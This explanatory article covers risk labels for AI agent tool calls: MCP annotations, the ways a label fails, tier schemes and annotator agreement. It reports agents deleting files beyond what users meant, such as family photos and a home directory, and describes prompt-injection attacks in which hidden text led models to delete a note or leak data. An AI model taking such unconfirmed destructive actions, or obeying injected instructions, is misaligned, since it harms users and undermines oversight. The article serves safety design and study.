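# Classifying the risk of AI actions: assigning the category, catching wrong labels, and telling those who rely on them

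## What is classified, who relies on it, and how a label goes wrong

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by using other software to read files, run commands, send messages and make payments. Many of these actions are harmless, but some can't be undone, and few people want to approve every one. Developers, companies and lawmakers therefore sort actions into categories such as "read-only", "destructive" or "high-risk". The category determines which actions run freely, which need a person's approval and which are blocked. If the category is wrong, or the people who rely on it misunderstand it, a dangerous action can run with nobody watching.

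### The shared folder

An invented case introduces most of the terms. An employee asks an agent to tidy a folder she shares with seven colleagues. The agent calls a tool for finding duplicate files, which an outside developer wrote and labelled "read-only". Her application asks for confirmation before running a tool unless the tool is labelled read-only, so this one runs at once. It deletes the older copy of each duplicate it finds, forty files in all. Some of these were not duplicates and only shared a name with a newer file.

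The call to the tool is an *action*, one step by which a system reads or changes something outside itself. "Read-only" is a *label*, the category recorded for an action, tool, request or system. A *relying party* is a person or program that decides something based on a label. Here the application relied on the label when it skipped the question, and the employee relied on it indirectly, because she expected to be asked before anything serious happened. Her colleagues didn't rely on the label but still lost files, because they were within the action's *blast radius*, which is how much, and how many people, an action can affect if it goes wrong.

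In this case a person chose the label. It was a tool annotation, which is a label that a tool's maker attaches to the tool. Other applications use a *classifier*, a program that assigns the label and is often itself a language model. A classifier could have inspected the call before it ran.

Real tools do not always match their makers' descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. It found a mismatch in 9.93% of 19,200 tools, and at least one mismatched tool on 35% of the 2,214 servers that offered them. One database tool was described as executing queries "safely" but ran any query without validation and saved the changes. The largest group of mismatches, 35.4%, were tools that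 did less than their descriptions claimed, while undeclared side effects made up 24.8%. The study also examined descriptions rather than read-only labels, so the 9.93% figure does not show how often tools labelled read-only delete data.

### What carries a label

A label on a **tool** covers every call to it, and its author writes it before knowing how anyone will use the tool. Such a label takes little work to assign, but it is coarse. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed 98,291 tools and concluded that the standard labels are widespread but give only rough hints. If a tool can either read or delete, depending on an option, a fixed label must either describe the tool's worst use or understate it.

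A label on a **single call** applies to one specific command run on specific files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that labels single calls by the company's coding agent. It is instructed to judge an action by its real effect rather than its surface text. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the classifier examines what the script does. A chain of joined commands counts as one action.

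A label on a **request** classifies what the user asked for. "Tidy the shared folder" would be labelled harmless almost anywhere, but the agent may then choose to delete files to do it. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local ones.

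A label on a **whole system** is usually based on the system's purpose, as with the EU AI Act's "high-risk" category. An office assistant outside that category can still delete everything in a folder, so a reassuring label on the system is weak evidence that a particular call is safe.

People also need to know the *system state*, meaning the facts about a system at a given moment that affect how far to trust it, such as which model is answering, which permission mode is on and which checks are running. The employee might have switched on automatic approval an hour earlier and forgotten. Even if every label were correct, she would then be wrong about what the agent could do without asking her.

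A label can itself change the state, including which model is running. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files. According to the article, the software around the model classified the script as risky and switched the work to a fallback model, Opus 5, and then to another, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory. The check worked, but the clean-up step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. According to Tom's Hardware, the switch to a weaker model probably contributed. That is conjecture, since nobody reran the task on the original model. Still, anyone deciding how closely to watch the test would have wanted to know which model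 was running it.

### Five ways a label fails

The shared folder can go wrong in five ways that look identical to the colleague who cannot find her file. They have different causes.

| Failure | What happened in the folder | Who can cause it | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when assigned | The developer overlooked a line of code that deletes | Tool developer, classifier, or the agent itself | The user and everyone who shares the files |
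| Right once, now out of date | An update added deletion and the label stayed | A developer who ships the change, or an application that keeps an old label | Users who approved the earlier version |
| Right for the tool, wrong for this call | The tool normally lists files, but the agent turned on its "remove" option | The agent, or whoever gave one label to a tool with many uses | Owners of whatever this call reaches |
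| Right but never shown | The tool carries "destructive" and the application ignores it | The application's developer | A user who would have refused |
| Stated falsely | The developer knows about the deletions and writes "read-only" to avoid the prompt | A dishonest developer, or an attacker who controls the server | Everyone who relies on the label, and honest developers whose labels lose credit |

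A label can be wrong from the start without any bad intent. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to organise his wife's desktop. The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, citing his own post, reports that the agent asked to delete temporary Office files and he agreed. It then deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs. Futurism quotes a screenshot in which the agent's message described running the deletion on what it had taken for "a separate empty folder". The agent had in effect given the folder the wrong label. The account is Davidov's, and the AI Incident Database records it as an allegation.

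Labels go out of date because tools change after people approve them. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the standard's July specification, allows a server's list of tools to change. An application can reuse its copy of the list for a set time, five minutes in the page's example, and may miss a change made during that time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, points out that the protocol also has no built-in way for an application to check that a tool has not changed since it was approved. This gap is larger because the approval may have been months ago.

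A label that is right for an action in general can be wrong for the particular files involved. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that had to clear out an old test copy of a project, which sounds safe. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which are folders that point to another location, and these led back to the live files. The clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 of those files. The source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A label can also fail because the wrong tool runs. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that when two servers offered tools with the same name, the code editor Cursor always ran the one listed first, whichever the model had selected. An accurate label on the selected tool could therefore describe a tool that never ran.

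A tool's risk also depends on the other tools in the same session. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol project gives the example of email search. If the agent also reads text from strangers and can send data out, an attacker can plant an instruction in that text that makes the agent search the mailbox and send the results elsewhere. A fixed label on the search tool can't cover this case. The project's working group on labels still lists as an open question whether labels should be able to change between calls.

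Correct labels often go unused. The same blog post reports that no MCP application shows the labels in its approval prompts. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that run MCP tools. In 39 of them, a "destructive" label changed nothing, because the products that ask for approval would have asked anyway and the rest ignore the label.

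A server can easily label a tool read-only when it deletes files, but it is hard to prove that the false label is deliberate. Shi and colleagues found a trading tool whose description said the user would explicitly approve each order before it was placed, but whose code submitted the order directly. The tool's author may have lied, or may have removed the approval step and forgotten to update the description, and the mismatch would look the same from the outside.

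### Misclassification and misreporting

*Misclassification* means giving an action a label that does not match what it does, whatever the cause. *Misreporting* means giving a relying party a false or materially incomplete account of a label, an action or a system state, knowingly or not. Either can occur alone. If the employee's application had told her "the developer describes this tool as read-only; nobody has checked", it would have reported the wrong label truthfully. If the tool had carried a correct "destructive" label and the application had hidden it, the application would have misreported by omission.

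The two usually occur together. The developer assigns a wrong label, the application presents it as fact ("this action changes nothing"), and the employee gets a false account even though the program's makers acted in good faith. Good faith matters for blame, but a developer who learns of the deletions and leaves the label in place is then misreporting knowingly.

Keeping the terms apart matters in practice because correcting the label fixes the misclassification and protects the next user, but somebody also has to tell the eight people who still believe their files are intact.

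### False negatives, false positives and the base rate

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 calls in the shared folder over a month, and 10 of them destroy something a colleague needs. The *base rate*, the share of all actions that are in fact dangerous, is 1%.

A classifier labels every call and marks 3 of the 10 dangerous ones as safe. These are false negatives. The *false negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions labelled safe, which here is 30%. The classifier also marks 99 of the 990 harmless calls as dangerous. These are false positives. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions labelled dangerous, which here is 10%. Although the false positive rate is lower, the employee gets 99 needless warnings and 7 useful ones, because harmless calls are so much more common.

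Both rates depend on someone having already decided which calls were dangerous. People and programs disagree about borderline calls. Yao and colleagues had human annotators check labels that language models had assigned. Of the 56 tools the annotators felt sure about, they disagreed with the models on 5. In each case, the models had labeled as "destructive" something the annotators considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

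### Why a wrong "safe" label can be worse than none

Under MCP's defaults, an application should assume that a tool with no label may change or destroy things, so a cautious application asks the user before running it. If the tool is labeled "read-only", the application doesn't ask. Yao and colleagues found that Microsoft's editor VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI does the same unless the tool is also marked destructive. A company's permission system can also rely on the label. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* shows administrators how to block every tool that does not have a read-only attribute, but a tool that deletes files and was given the attribute by mistake would not be blocked.

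In the shared folder case, the employee had no chance to stop because the wrong label suppressed the prompt that an unlabelled tool would have produced.

Yao and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by pairing destructive tools with 25 applications. Currently, 60.7% of the pairs run with no enforced human approval. If every application asked for approval before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share would drop to 5.4%, and all the remaining pairs would involve destructive tools labelled as safe. The 5.4% figure is probably an underestimate, because adding destructive tools that the automated search had missed raised it to at least 10.6% across all 41 products.

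Even with those exemptions, ignoring "safe" labels altogether would raise the share of cases in which users are asked about a harmless tool from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people who see that many prompts stop reading them.

The argument also assumes that a wrong label removes a check. Of the 41 products, 32 have no approval step by default, so in those a wrong label removes no prompt. Where a prompt exists, it may not prevent much harm. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not show how often people would approve a disaster, but it suggests a habit of clicking through. Davidov was prompted and said yes because the prompt described temporary files. The extra harm from a wrong "safe" label, compared with no label, is the damage multiplied by the chance that the missing check would have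 prevented it. That chance could be high if the user is attentive and the prompt is accurate, but it may be close to zero if the user is tired.

A wrong "safe" label can also delay discovery, since nobody checks for missing files after a call labeled read-only. Davidov learned of his loss at once from the agent's message, and he got the photographs back because Apple keeps deleted files for 30 days. If the company in the invented case also kept deleted files for 30 days, a colleague who first opened the shared folder six weeks later would be too late to recover them.

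## Defining the categories

Categories need definitions precise enough that two people labeling the same action independently usually choose the same label. An error rate means little until people agree on which labels are right. In Yao and colleagues' study, people and models disagreed even about how to label renaming a project.

A word like "dangerous" is too vague to define a risk category because it mixes several facts about an action. It works better to assess each fact separately, then combine the results into a risk tier.

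### Six questions about an action

**Does it change or disclose anything?** An action that only reads doesn't change files, accounts or settings, but it can still lead to harm, since an agent that has read a customer database can pass the contents on. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, treats a read-only agent as less risky than one that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval, but adds that the read-only agent's authority over data can raise its risk materially.

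**Can anyone undo it, and for how long?** *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) builds test scenarios for agents by varying one risk factor at a time. It separates whether someone can restore the data from whether someone can take back the consequences. Deleting a confidential post doesn't take back the consequences, because people have already read it. The answer also depends on where the action runs. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents' actions on a seven-level scale and counts adding text to a file as irreversible, because the test drive keeps no old versions. The same action would be reversible on a drive that keeps them. The answer should include any time limit, such as the 30 days in Davidov's case.

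**How large is the blast radius?** Restarting one server touches one machine, but a hundred services may depend on it. Annotators will disagree on whether to record one or a hundred unless the scheme defines what to count. Shang and colleagues use "scale" to count only what the action touches directly, and they record anything that depends on those targets separately. They also record the target's sensitivity separately, so an action on health records can be classified differently from one on the same number of routine logs.

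**Does it reach outsiders?** The scheme has to define "outsider". Owiredu-Ashley counts everyone except the user, so an action that affects a colleague or a shared calendar reaches outsiders. A company might instead count only people who aren't on its staff. Either definition works if it is written down, but without one, a change to a shared folder could be labeled either way.

**Does the action change permissions?** Sharing a folder or issuing an access token may do no immediate damage, but it lets someone else act later, and no label on the original call covers what they do.

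**Did anyone authorise it?** This question differs from the others because an authorised deletion destroys just as much as an unauthorised one. People also disagree about what a request covers. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses pairs of scenarios that have the same proposed action and differ only in the user's request. In one pair, an agent proposes to move a meeting after the user has asked it either to do so or only to check for conflicts. When the request no longer covered the action, the rate at which ten language models chose to go ahead fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among three human annotators, the share of votes for going ahead fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%.

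Authorisation is better recorded separately from the risk tier. Owiredu-Ashley's scale combines the two. An outside email gets the lowest level if the user requested it, and the fifth of seven if it was sent for an attacker. This suits the scale's purpose of grading attacks afterwards, when the attacker's goal is known. But an application deciding beforehand whether to run a call usually doesn't know whose goal the call serves.

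Shang and colleagues also treat oversight, such as a confirmation prompt, as a risk factor. A label used to decide whether to show a prompt should not take that prompt into account. Otherwise the prompt lowers the tier, and the lower tier removes the prompt that justified it.

When the answers are combined, the worst one should usually determine the category, because an average would let several reassuring answers cancel one alarming answer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives a typical tool-using agent an average score of 2.08 across its dimensions, but places it in Tier 3, "High Risk", because it scores 3 on how far the system reaches and on the routes by which data can leave.

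The questions overlap in practice. Pochampally reviewed 24 pairs meant to differ only in stakes or only in reversibility, and found that 13 also differed in some other way. Separate answers are still useful because they show which question two annotators disagreed on.

### Why the tool's name is not enough

The scheme that takes the least effort sorts tools by name. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a keyword scheme that puts 920 tools in a low tier, 27 in a medium tier and 21 in a high tier. A tool called "run-code" is medium and one called "python_exec" is high, though both names suggest running code. A command-line tool is high even when the command only lists a folder. Two people applying the keyword list would always agree, so agreement alone doesn't make a scheme good.

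In Owiredu-Ashley's test environment, a tool's name is not always enough to determine the level of a call. Of the ten tools that can change something, five can fall into either of two levels. The level for sending an email or creating a calendar event depends on the recipient, which appears in the call's arguments (the values the agent fills in, such as an address or a file path). Rescheduling or cancelling an event is harder to classify because the call may contain only the event's identifier, so someone has to look up who was invited.

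The unit to classify is therefore the call with its arguments, plus any facts needed to interpret them. This means nobody can assign the final label until the agent has filled in the arguments, just before the call runs. The four standard MCP hints are available earlier because they describe the tool rather than a particular call.

### Three published schemes

Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, studied when a small language model should hand a step to a larger one, and sorted calendar, email and file calls into four tiers for the purpose:

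- **R0** covers reading, such as searching for calendar events.
- **R1** covers reversible changes with little impact, such as saving an unsent draft or renaming a file in the user's own workspace.
- **R2** covers changes that outsiders can see or that involve money or privacy, such as emailing an outside recipient or moving a meeting and notifying those invited.
- **R3** covers destructive actions and those that are hard to reverse, such as permanently deleting a file or deleting emails in bulk.

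Younesi assigns the tier to the call rather than the tool, and describes the tiers as a research annotation, not a security standard. The definitions leave some room for disagreement. A sent email is hard to reverse, so a literal reader would put it in R3, but Younesi lists it under R2. Younesi also notes that a bulk export can rank above a narrow search, but R1 and R2 are defined by changes, and an export changes nothing. The definitions don't treat permissions separately and don't mention authorisation.

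Stanford's *Know Your Risks* is a university policy page that classifies whole AI systems as Low, Moderate or High risk. It considers the data a system handles, what it can do, and how independently it works. Each level applies to a system that meets "any of the following" conditions, so the levels can overlap. For example, an assistant that looks up patient records for internal use meets one condition for Low, because its purpose is internal and informational, and one for High, because it handles health data. Stanford presumably intends the higher level to apply, and could add a sentence to say so.

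Stanford assigns a risk level to the whole system, so a High system's harmless lookups get the same level as its irreversible changes. It partly makes up for this with a separate list of actions that need human approval: external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to official records. The list comes close to a scheme for classifying individual calls, but it treats moving a file to the trash the same as permanently erasing it.

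*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, sorts risks by kind instead of severity. It gives each unsafe record of an agent's work three labels: where the risk came from (8 categories), how the agent went wrong (14) and what harm followed (10). Separate labels for cause and behaviour avoid a confusion found in many lists, which present "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" as alternatives. A single incident can involve both, because an injected instruction is a cause and the access is what the agent then did.

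AgentDoG's three labels are useful for investigating an incident, but an application can't use them to decide whether to ask for approval before the next call. They aren't ranked by severity, and they apply to a whole sequence of steps. None of the ten harm categories mentions deleted data, so two people could put the loss of a folder of photographs in different categories.

Classifying by cause is also difficult before a call runs, because the application often can't tell what led to the call. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts some tool-related harms by root cause rather than by what the agent visibly did. Under such a rule, a deletion planted by an attacker and one that came from a mistyped path belong in different categories, even though the files are lost either way.

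### Six calls classified

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out her downloads and tell a supplier that the new price list is ready. The table applies Younesi's and Owiredu-Ashley's definitions to six calls the agent might make. Neither author labelled these exact calls. The last column shows the level each call would reach if it served an attacker's goal. The deletion tool comes from Pochampally's scenarios, in which the trash keeps files for 30 days.

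| Call | Can anyone undo it? | Whom it reaches | Changes access? | Younesi | Owiredu-Ashley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search files for "price list" | Nothing to undo | Only the user | No | R0 | L0 |
| Save a draft email to the supplier | Yes | Only the user | No | R1 | L2 |
| Remove preview.png, mode "trash" | Yes, for 30 days | Only the user | No | R1 | L2 |
| Remove preview.png, mode "permanent" | No | Only the user | No | R3 | L3 |
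| Send the email to the supplier | No | An outsider | No | R2 | L4 |
| Share the team folder with the supplier, permission "edit" | Only in part | An outsider and the whole team | Yes | R2 | L5 |

The two removal calls use the same tool on the same file, and a single argument moves the call from R1 to R3.

The two scales also rank the last three calls in opposite orders. Younesi gives most weight to lasting loss and puts permanent deletion at the top, while Owiredu-Ashley gives most weight to other people and their access and puts deletion below the email and the shared folder. A company that worries about leaks will prefer Owiredu-Ashley's order, and a photographer will prefer Younesi's. Because "high-risk" means different things on the two scales, a label passed between organisations should include the answers it was based on.

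R2 seems too low for giving the supplier edit access, which lets them delete everything in the team folder. Younesi's R2 example only lets an outsider view one file. A rule that any grant of edit access is R3 would fix this. R3 seems too high for deleting a thumbnail. Shang and colleagues would score the permanent deletion of unimportant files high on irreversibility but low on sensitivity, and a scheme could make a written exception for files the agent created during the task.

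The user's request covers the search, the draft, the trash and the email, but not sharing the folder. Whether it covers permanent deletion is arguable, since her words fit that as well as they fit the trash. The agent should ask in cases like this.

### Rules for the cases the definitions miss

An action that nobody has classified needs its own label, "unknown". *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions before they run, has an explicit unknown action type and a "review" verdict that sends a case to a person or a second policy. The application should treat an unknown action as top-tier until someone classifies it. If only one answer is missing, the annotator should assume the riskier one. For example, if nobody knows whether a drive keeps old versions, the annotator should assume it doesn't. The records should keep "unknown" separate from "high" so that a team can tell whether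 its workload is dangerous or its classification scheme is unfinished.

A chain of steps should rank at least as high as its worst step, but that rule alone misses harm that comes from combining steps. An agent may copy a customer list into a private file, which looks minor, and then attach the file to a routine outside email. The steps may also be spread across several agents, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that agents can together carry out an action that none could carry out alone. Annotators therefore need to judge each step in light of the earlier ones. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) gave annotators the user's intent, the earlier steps, the final action and the relevant policies when the risk depended on what came before. Its automated auditor agreed well with the majority of annotators on those cases.

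Even strong models have trouble classifying chains of actions. Owiredu-Ashley reserves the top level, L6, for chains whose steps grow more severe, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the sent record. Three language models that graded the recorded actions put every such chain at L4, because they detected the outside email but missed the escalation. The sample had only a few such chains, but a fixed rule that checks for them is easy to add.

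*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests phone-using agents, offers a workable procedure for borderline cases. Two experts independently labelled each case and flagged the ambiguous ones, and a third expert settled any that remained unresolved. The researchers calculated agreement before the third expert stepped in, because agreement measured after a discussion mostly reflects the discussion. A team should then add each settled case to the written rules as an example. Until a case is settled, the higher tier should apply.

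Settling every case with a single final label hides disagreements between annotators. Pochampally left disagreements unresolved and released all three annotators' votes. Of 156 scenarios, 70 had two-to-one votes and 7 had no majority. A scheme's owner learns more from those 77 cases than from the unanimous ones, because they show which definitions need work.

Stanford requires classification before deployment, an update whenever a system's capabilities change, and a yearly review at the High level. For single calls, scheduled reviews matter less than events that change the classification: a tool gains an option, a storage provider shortens how long it keeps deleted files, or an incident falls between two tiers. The scheme should otherwise stay fixed while anyone is testing against it. Younesi set the tier boundaries before the final test so that the results couldn't influence them.

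### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators chose the same label. It flatters any scheme in which one label is common. Suppose two engineers, A and B, label the same 100 calls:

| | B: safe | B: needs approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: needs approval** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

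They agree on 90 calls. But each of them says "safe" 90% of the time, so if they had both labelled at random at that rate, they would have agreed on "safe" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and on "needs approval" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

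A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reading that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. The engineers fall short because, as the table shows, they agreed on only 5 of the 15 calls that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the engineers had agreed on 45 safe calls and 45 risky ones and disagreed on the other 10, five each way, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A team should therefore publish the whole table and include enough risky calls in the test to measure agreement on that rare label. For ordered tiers, weighted kappa penalises confusing R0 with R3 more heavily than confusing R0 with R1.

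### Few tiers or many

A test that labels attacks only as successes or failures gives very different actions the same label. Owiredu-Ashley compares an agent that saves an attacker's note in a private file with one that gives an outsider access to a sensitive document. Both count as successes, but anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent would want to know which one happened.

Finer labels are harder to apply consistently. Pochampally's annotators chose among four responses: act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.41 to 0.48, and it rose to between 0.47 and 0.60 when the only question was whether to act. The annotators were three computer science students, and they chose responses rather than risk tiers, so the exact values may not apply to other annotators or to risk tiers. AgentDoG reports a similar pattern for models. Its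 best model reached 92.8% accuracy when classifying behavior as safe or unsafe, but no model exceeded 32.4% when it had to pick one of the 14 ways an agent can go wrong. The reference labels came largely from a vote among four other models, so some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the labels.

Four levels can work, however. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people who rated the risk of tool calls from 0 to 3 gave exactly the same score 91.5% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, which could account for much of the agreement if most of the calls were harmless. Counting scores one level apart as agreement raised it only to 91.7%, so nearly all the disagreements were by two or more levels. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) provides stronger evidence, but from a different task, moderating requests that include images. Its two annotators agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 choices among allow,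 warn, review and refuse. Kappa was 0.82 where both chose a middle label (warn or review), but that excludes cases where only one of them did.

Defining each category clearly and tying it to a different response probably matters more than the number of categories. If an application can only run a call, ask about it or block it, a fourth tier adds a boundary for annotators to disagree about and changes nothing for the user. Finer detail is better kept in the answers to the six questions, most of which are narrower than "how risky is this?" If those answers are stored with the label, a company that later decides to treat every outside email as R3 can find and relabel only the affected calls.

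## Deciding whose label to trust

An application usually can't verify a label before a call runs, so it has to judge whoever assigned the label, including what they could see when they chose it and what they gain from rating the call low risk.

### Four parties who can assign a label

| Who assigns it | What they know | What they usually can't see | What a low-risk label gains them |
|---|---|---|---|
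| The tool's maker | The code | Who will use the tool, on which files, beside which other tools | Fewer prompts that annoy users |
| The acting agent | The user's request and the arguments of the call | The tool's code, or whether a text it read came from an attacker | A finished task without an interruption |
| A separate classifier | Whatever its operator passes to it | The tool's code, in most cases | Nothing, though its operator may want fewer prompts |
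| The user's organisation | Which data is sensitive and which servers are its own | The code of outside tools, unless someone reads it | Faster work, set against the cost of any loss |

A tool's maker knows it best but also has the most obvious reason to understate its risk. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, makers complained that ChatGPT showed a "write" badge and asked for confirmation on every call, although they had labelled their tools read-only. One found it tedious to keep allowing harmless queries. They may well have been right about their own tools, but the maker of a tool that does write would find the prompts just as tedious. Regulators have to deal with the same conflict of interest where the law lets providers assess the risk of their own systems.

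The agent knows what the user asked for, but it judges its own tool calls poorly. Yao and colleagues built a test server whose deletion tool ran only if the caller set a "confirm" flag. When the user had asked for a deletion, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without asking anyone. The researchers then hid an instruction to delete a second note, "tax records 2025", in text the agent would read. In the runs where the hidden text didn't mention the flag, five low-cost models made 169 attempts to delete that note, and 127 succeeded because the model set the flag itself. An attacker who can steer an agent's action can therefore steer its label too. Stronger models may ignore such instructions more often, and DeepSeek's model never followed one, but when a model does follow one, its own label can't be relied on to stop the action.

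A separate classifier, such as the one in Claude Code, has no task of its own to finish. Its weakness is that it relies on someone else's description of the tool.

The organisation has the most balanced incentives, because it benefits from uninterrupted work but also loses files when a label is wrong. It doesn't have time to inspect every tool, so in practice it starts from the maker's label. For most agents' tools, that label is a set of MCP annotations.

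### The four hints

Annotations became part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard in March 2025. They consist of a display title and four yes-or-no hints. The MCP project's blog post on annotations gives a cautious default for each hint and an example of how an application might use the hint.

| Hint | What "true" declares | Default if the maker says nothing | What an application may do |
|---|---|---|---|
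| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may be destructive, such as deleting or overwriting, and not only additive | True | Show a warning before running it |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

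The second hint matters only if the first is false, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything. An application can also combine hints. Yao and colleagues found that Codex CLI doesn't prompt the user before running a tool labeled both non-destructive and confined to a closed domain, even if the tool writes. For example, a tool with those labels that adds rows to a local database would run without a prompt.

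The idempotent hint matters most when a reply goes missing. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. A value of "true" indicates that the call is safe to repeat, but Trofimov and Novikov point out that the hint supplies no key for the server to recognise a repeated request. It also gives the agent no way to ask whether the first payment went through.

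The open-world hint is the hardest for a tool's maker to set, because what counts as "outside" depends on where the tool runs. One company may count everything beyond its own network as outside, and another everything beyond the user's machine. Only the organisation using the tool can know which meaning applies.

The standard requires applications to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each application decides which servers to trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to rely on their labels, far more than someone who installs a server found on the internet. According to the blog post, though, most applications trust any server the user has installed. In those applications, a user who installs an unfamiliar server accepts all its labels, probably without knowing that it has any.

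### Whether an unverifiable label has any use

The standard's designers debated this before annotations were adopted. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if an application could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that applications should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title, and especially those that describe what a tool does.

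As a compromise, the designers called every annotation a hint, required applications to treat hints as untrusted by default, and let each application set how much weight to give them.

The cautious defaults add force to Spahr-Summers's question. A cautious application already assumes the worst on all four counts when a tool's maker gives no hints, so declaring the tool destructive doesn't change the application's behaviour. Only hints that lower the risk do, and a dishonest or careless maker can misuse them. The blog post acknowledges that skipping a confirmation for a tool labelled read-only makes sense only if the application trusts the label.

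Hints still have good uses. An honest "destructive" hint can justify a stronger warning than a missing one, because so many makers leave the field empty. A company's policy engine (a program that applies its rules to each call) can treat a hint as one signal and check it against others. Following Hosmer's rule would lose little where servers are unknown, but the rule doesn't help decide which servers to trust. The compromise leaves that decision to application developers, and most haven't made it. In nearly all the products that Yao and colleagues traced, a "destructive" hint has no effect.

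### Hints and contracts

A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers set it incorrectly. A contract is an enforced guarantee. The blog post argues that if a label is useful only when it is true, the guarantee belongs in the authorisation system or the environment where the tool runs, because an annotation can't provide it. In the shared-folder case, "read-only" was a hint. If the employee's company had given the tool an account without permission to delete, that would have been a contract, and the forty files would have survived regardless of the label.

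A tool's maker can also build a contract into the server by having it refuse to act until a person answers. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server send a question to the user through the application, but not every application supports it. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask by default before a destructive action. When the application can't pass the question on, 30 of them go ahead, 100 instead accept a flag that the model can set, and 38 refuse. Makers could truthfully describe all 168 as asking for confirmation, but only the 38 that refuse guarantee that a person answers before the tool acts.

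Some server makers deliberately leave the check to the application. Yao and colleagues cite a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default because its makers assume that applications already ask before destructive calls. Most of the applications Yao and colleagues examined don't ask, and their makers have assumed that the server handles confirmation.

Trofimov and Novikov propose that declarations about tools should separate properties that someone has established from those that are assumed or unknown. An agent that books a flight assuming it can cancel may find that the ticket is non-refundable. An organisation could make this distinction in its own records now by noting beside each label whether anyone has tested it.

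### Risk that no single tool carries

Even an honest maker can't label the risk that arises from combining tools, as the email-search example in the first section showed. The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Researchers demonstrated such an attack with a malicious event description in Google Calendar, an MCP server that read the calendar, and a tool that could run code on the user's machine. The danger came from the code-running tool, which the calendar server's maker couldn't have known about.

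The full set of tools is visible only to the application or the organisation. As one defence, the application can treat a session as tainted once a tool has returned text from outside, and from then on block any call that could send data out or refer it to a person. The open-world hint helps identify tools that bring in such text. None of the four hints identifies a tool that reads private data, so the application needs another source for that information.

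Several proposals to extend the standard try to fill this gap. In March 2026 five were open:

- Trust and sensitivity annotations, which GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after running into gaps in live use (draft)
- A broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces (draft)
- unsafeOutputHint (proposal)
- secretHint (proposal)
- trustedHint (proposal)

An interest group was then forming to consider the proposals together, with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, among others. These companies build both servers and applications, so they both write labels and rely on them. By July the Model Context Protocol project had given the group a charter, which referred to six proposals, all still open. The questions before the group include whether the current four hints are adequate, whether a tool's response should carry its own labels, and whether some labels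 should be worked out while the tool runs. At the end of that month, Trofimov and Novikov surveyed the official registry and recorded the original four hints.

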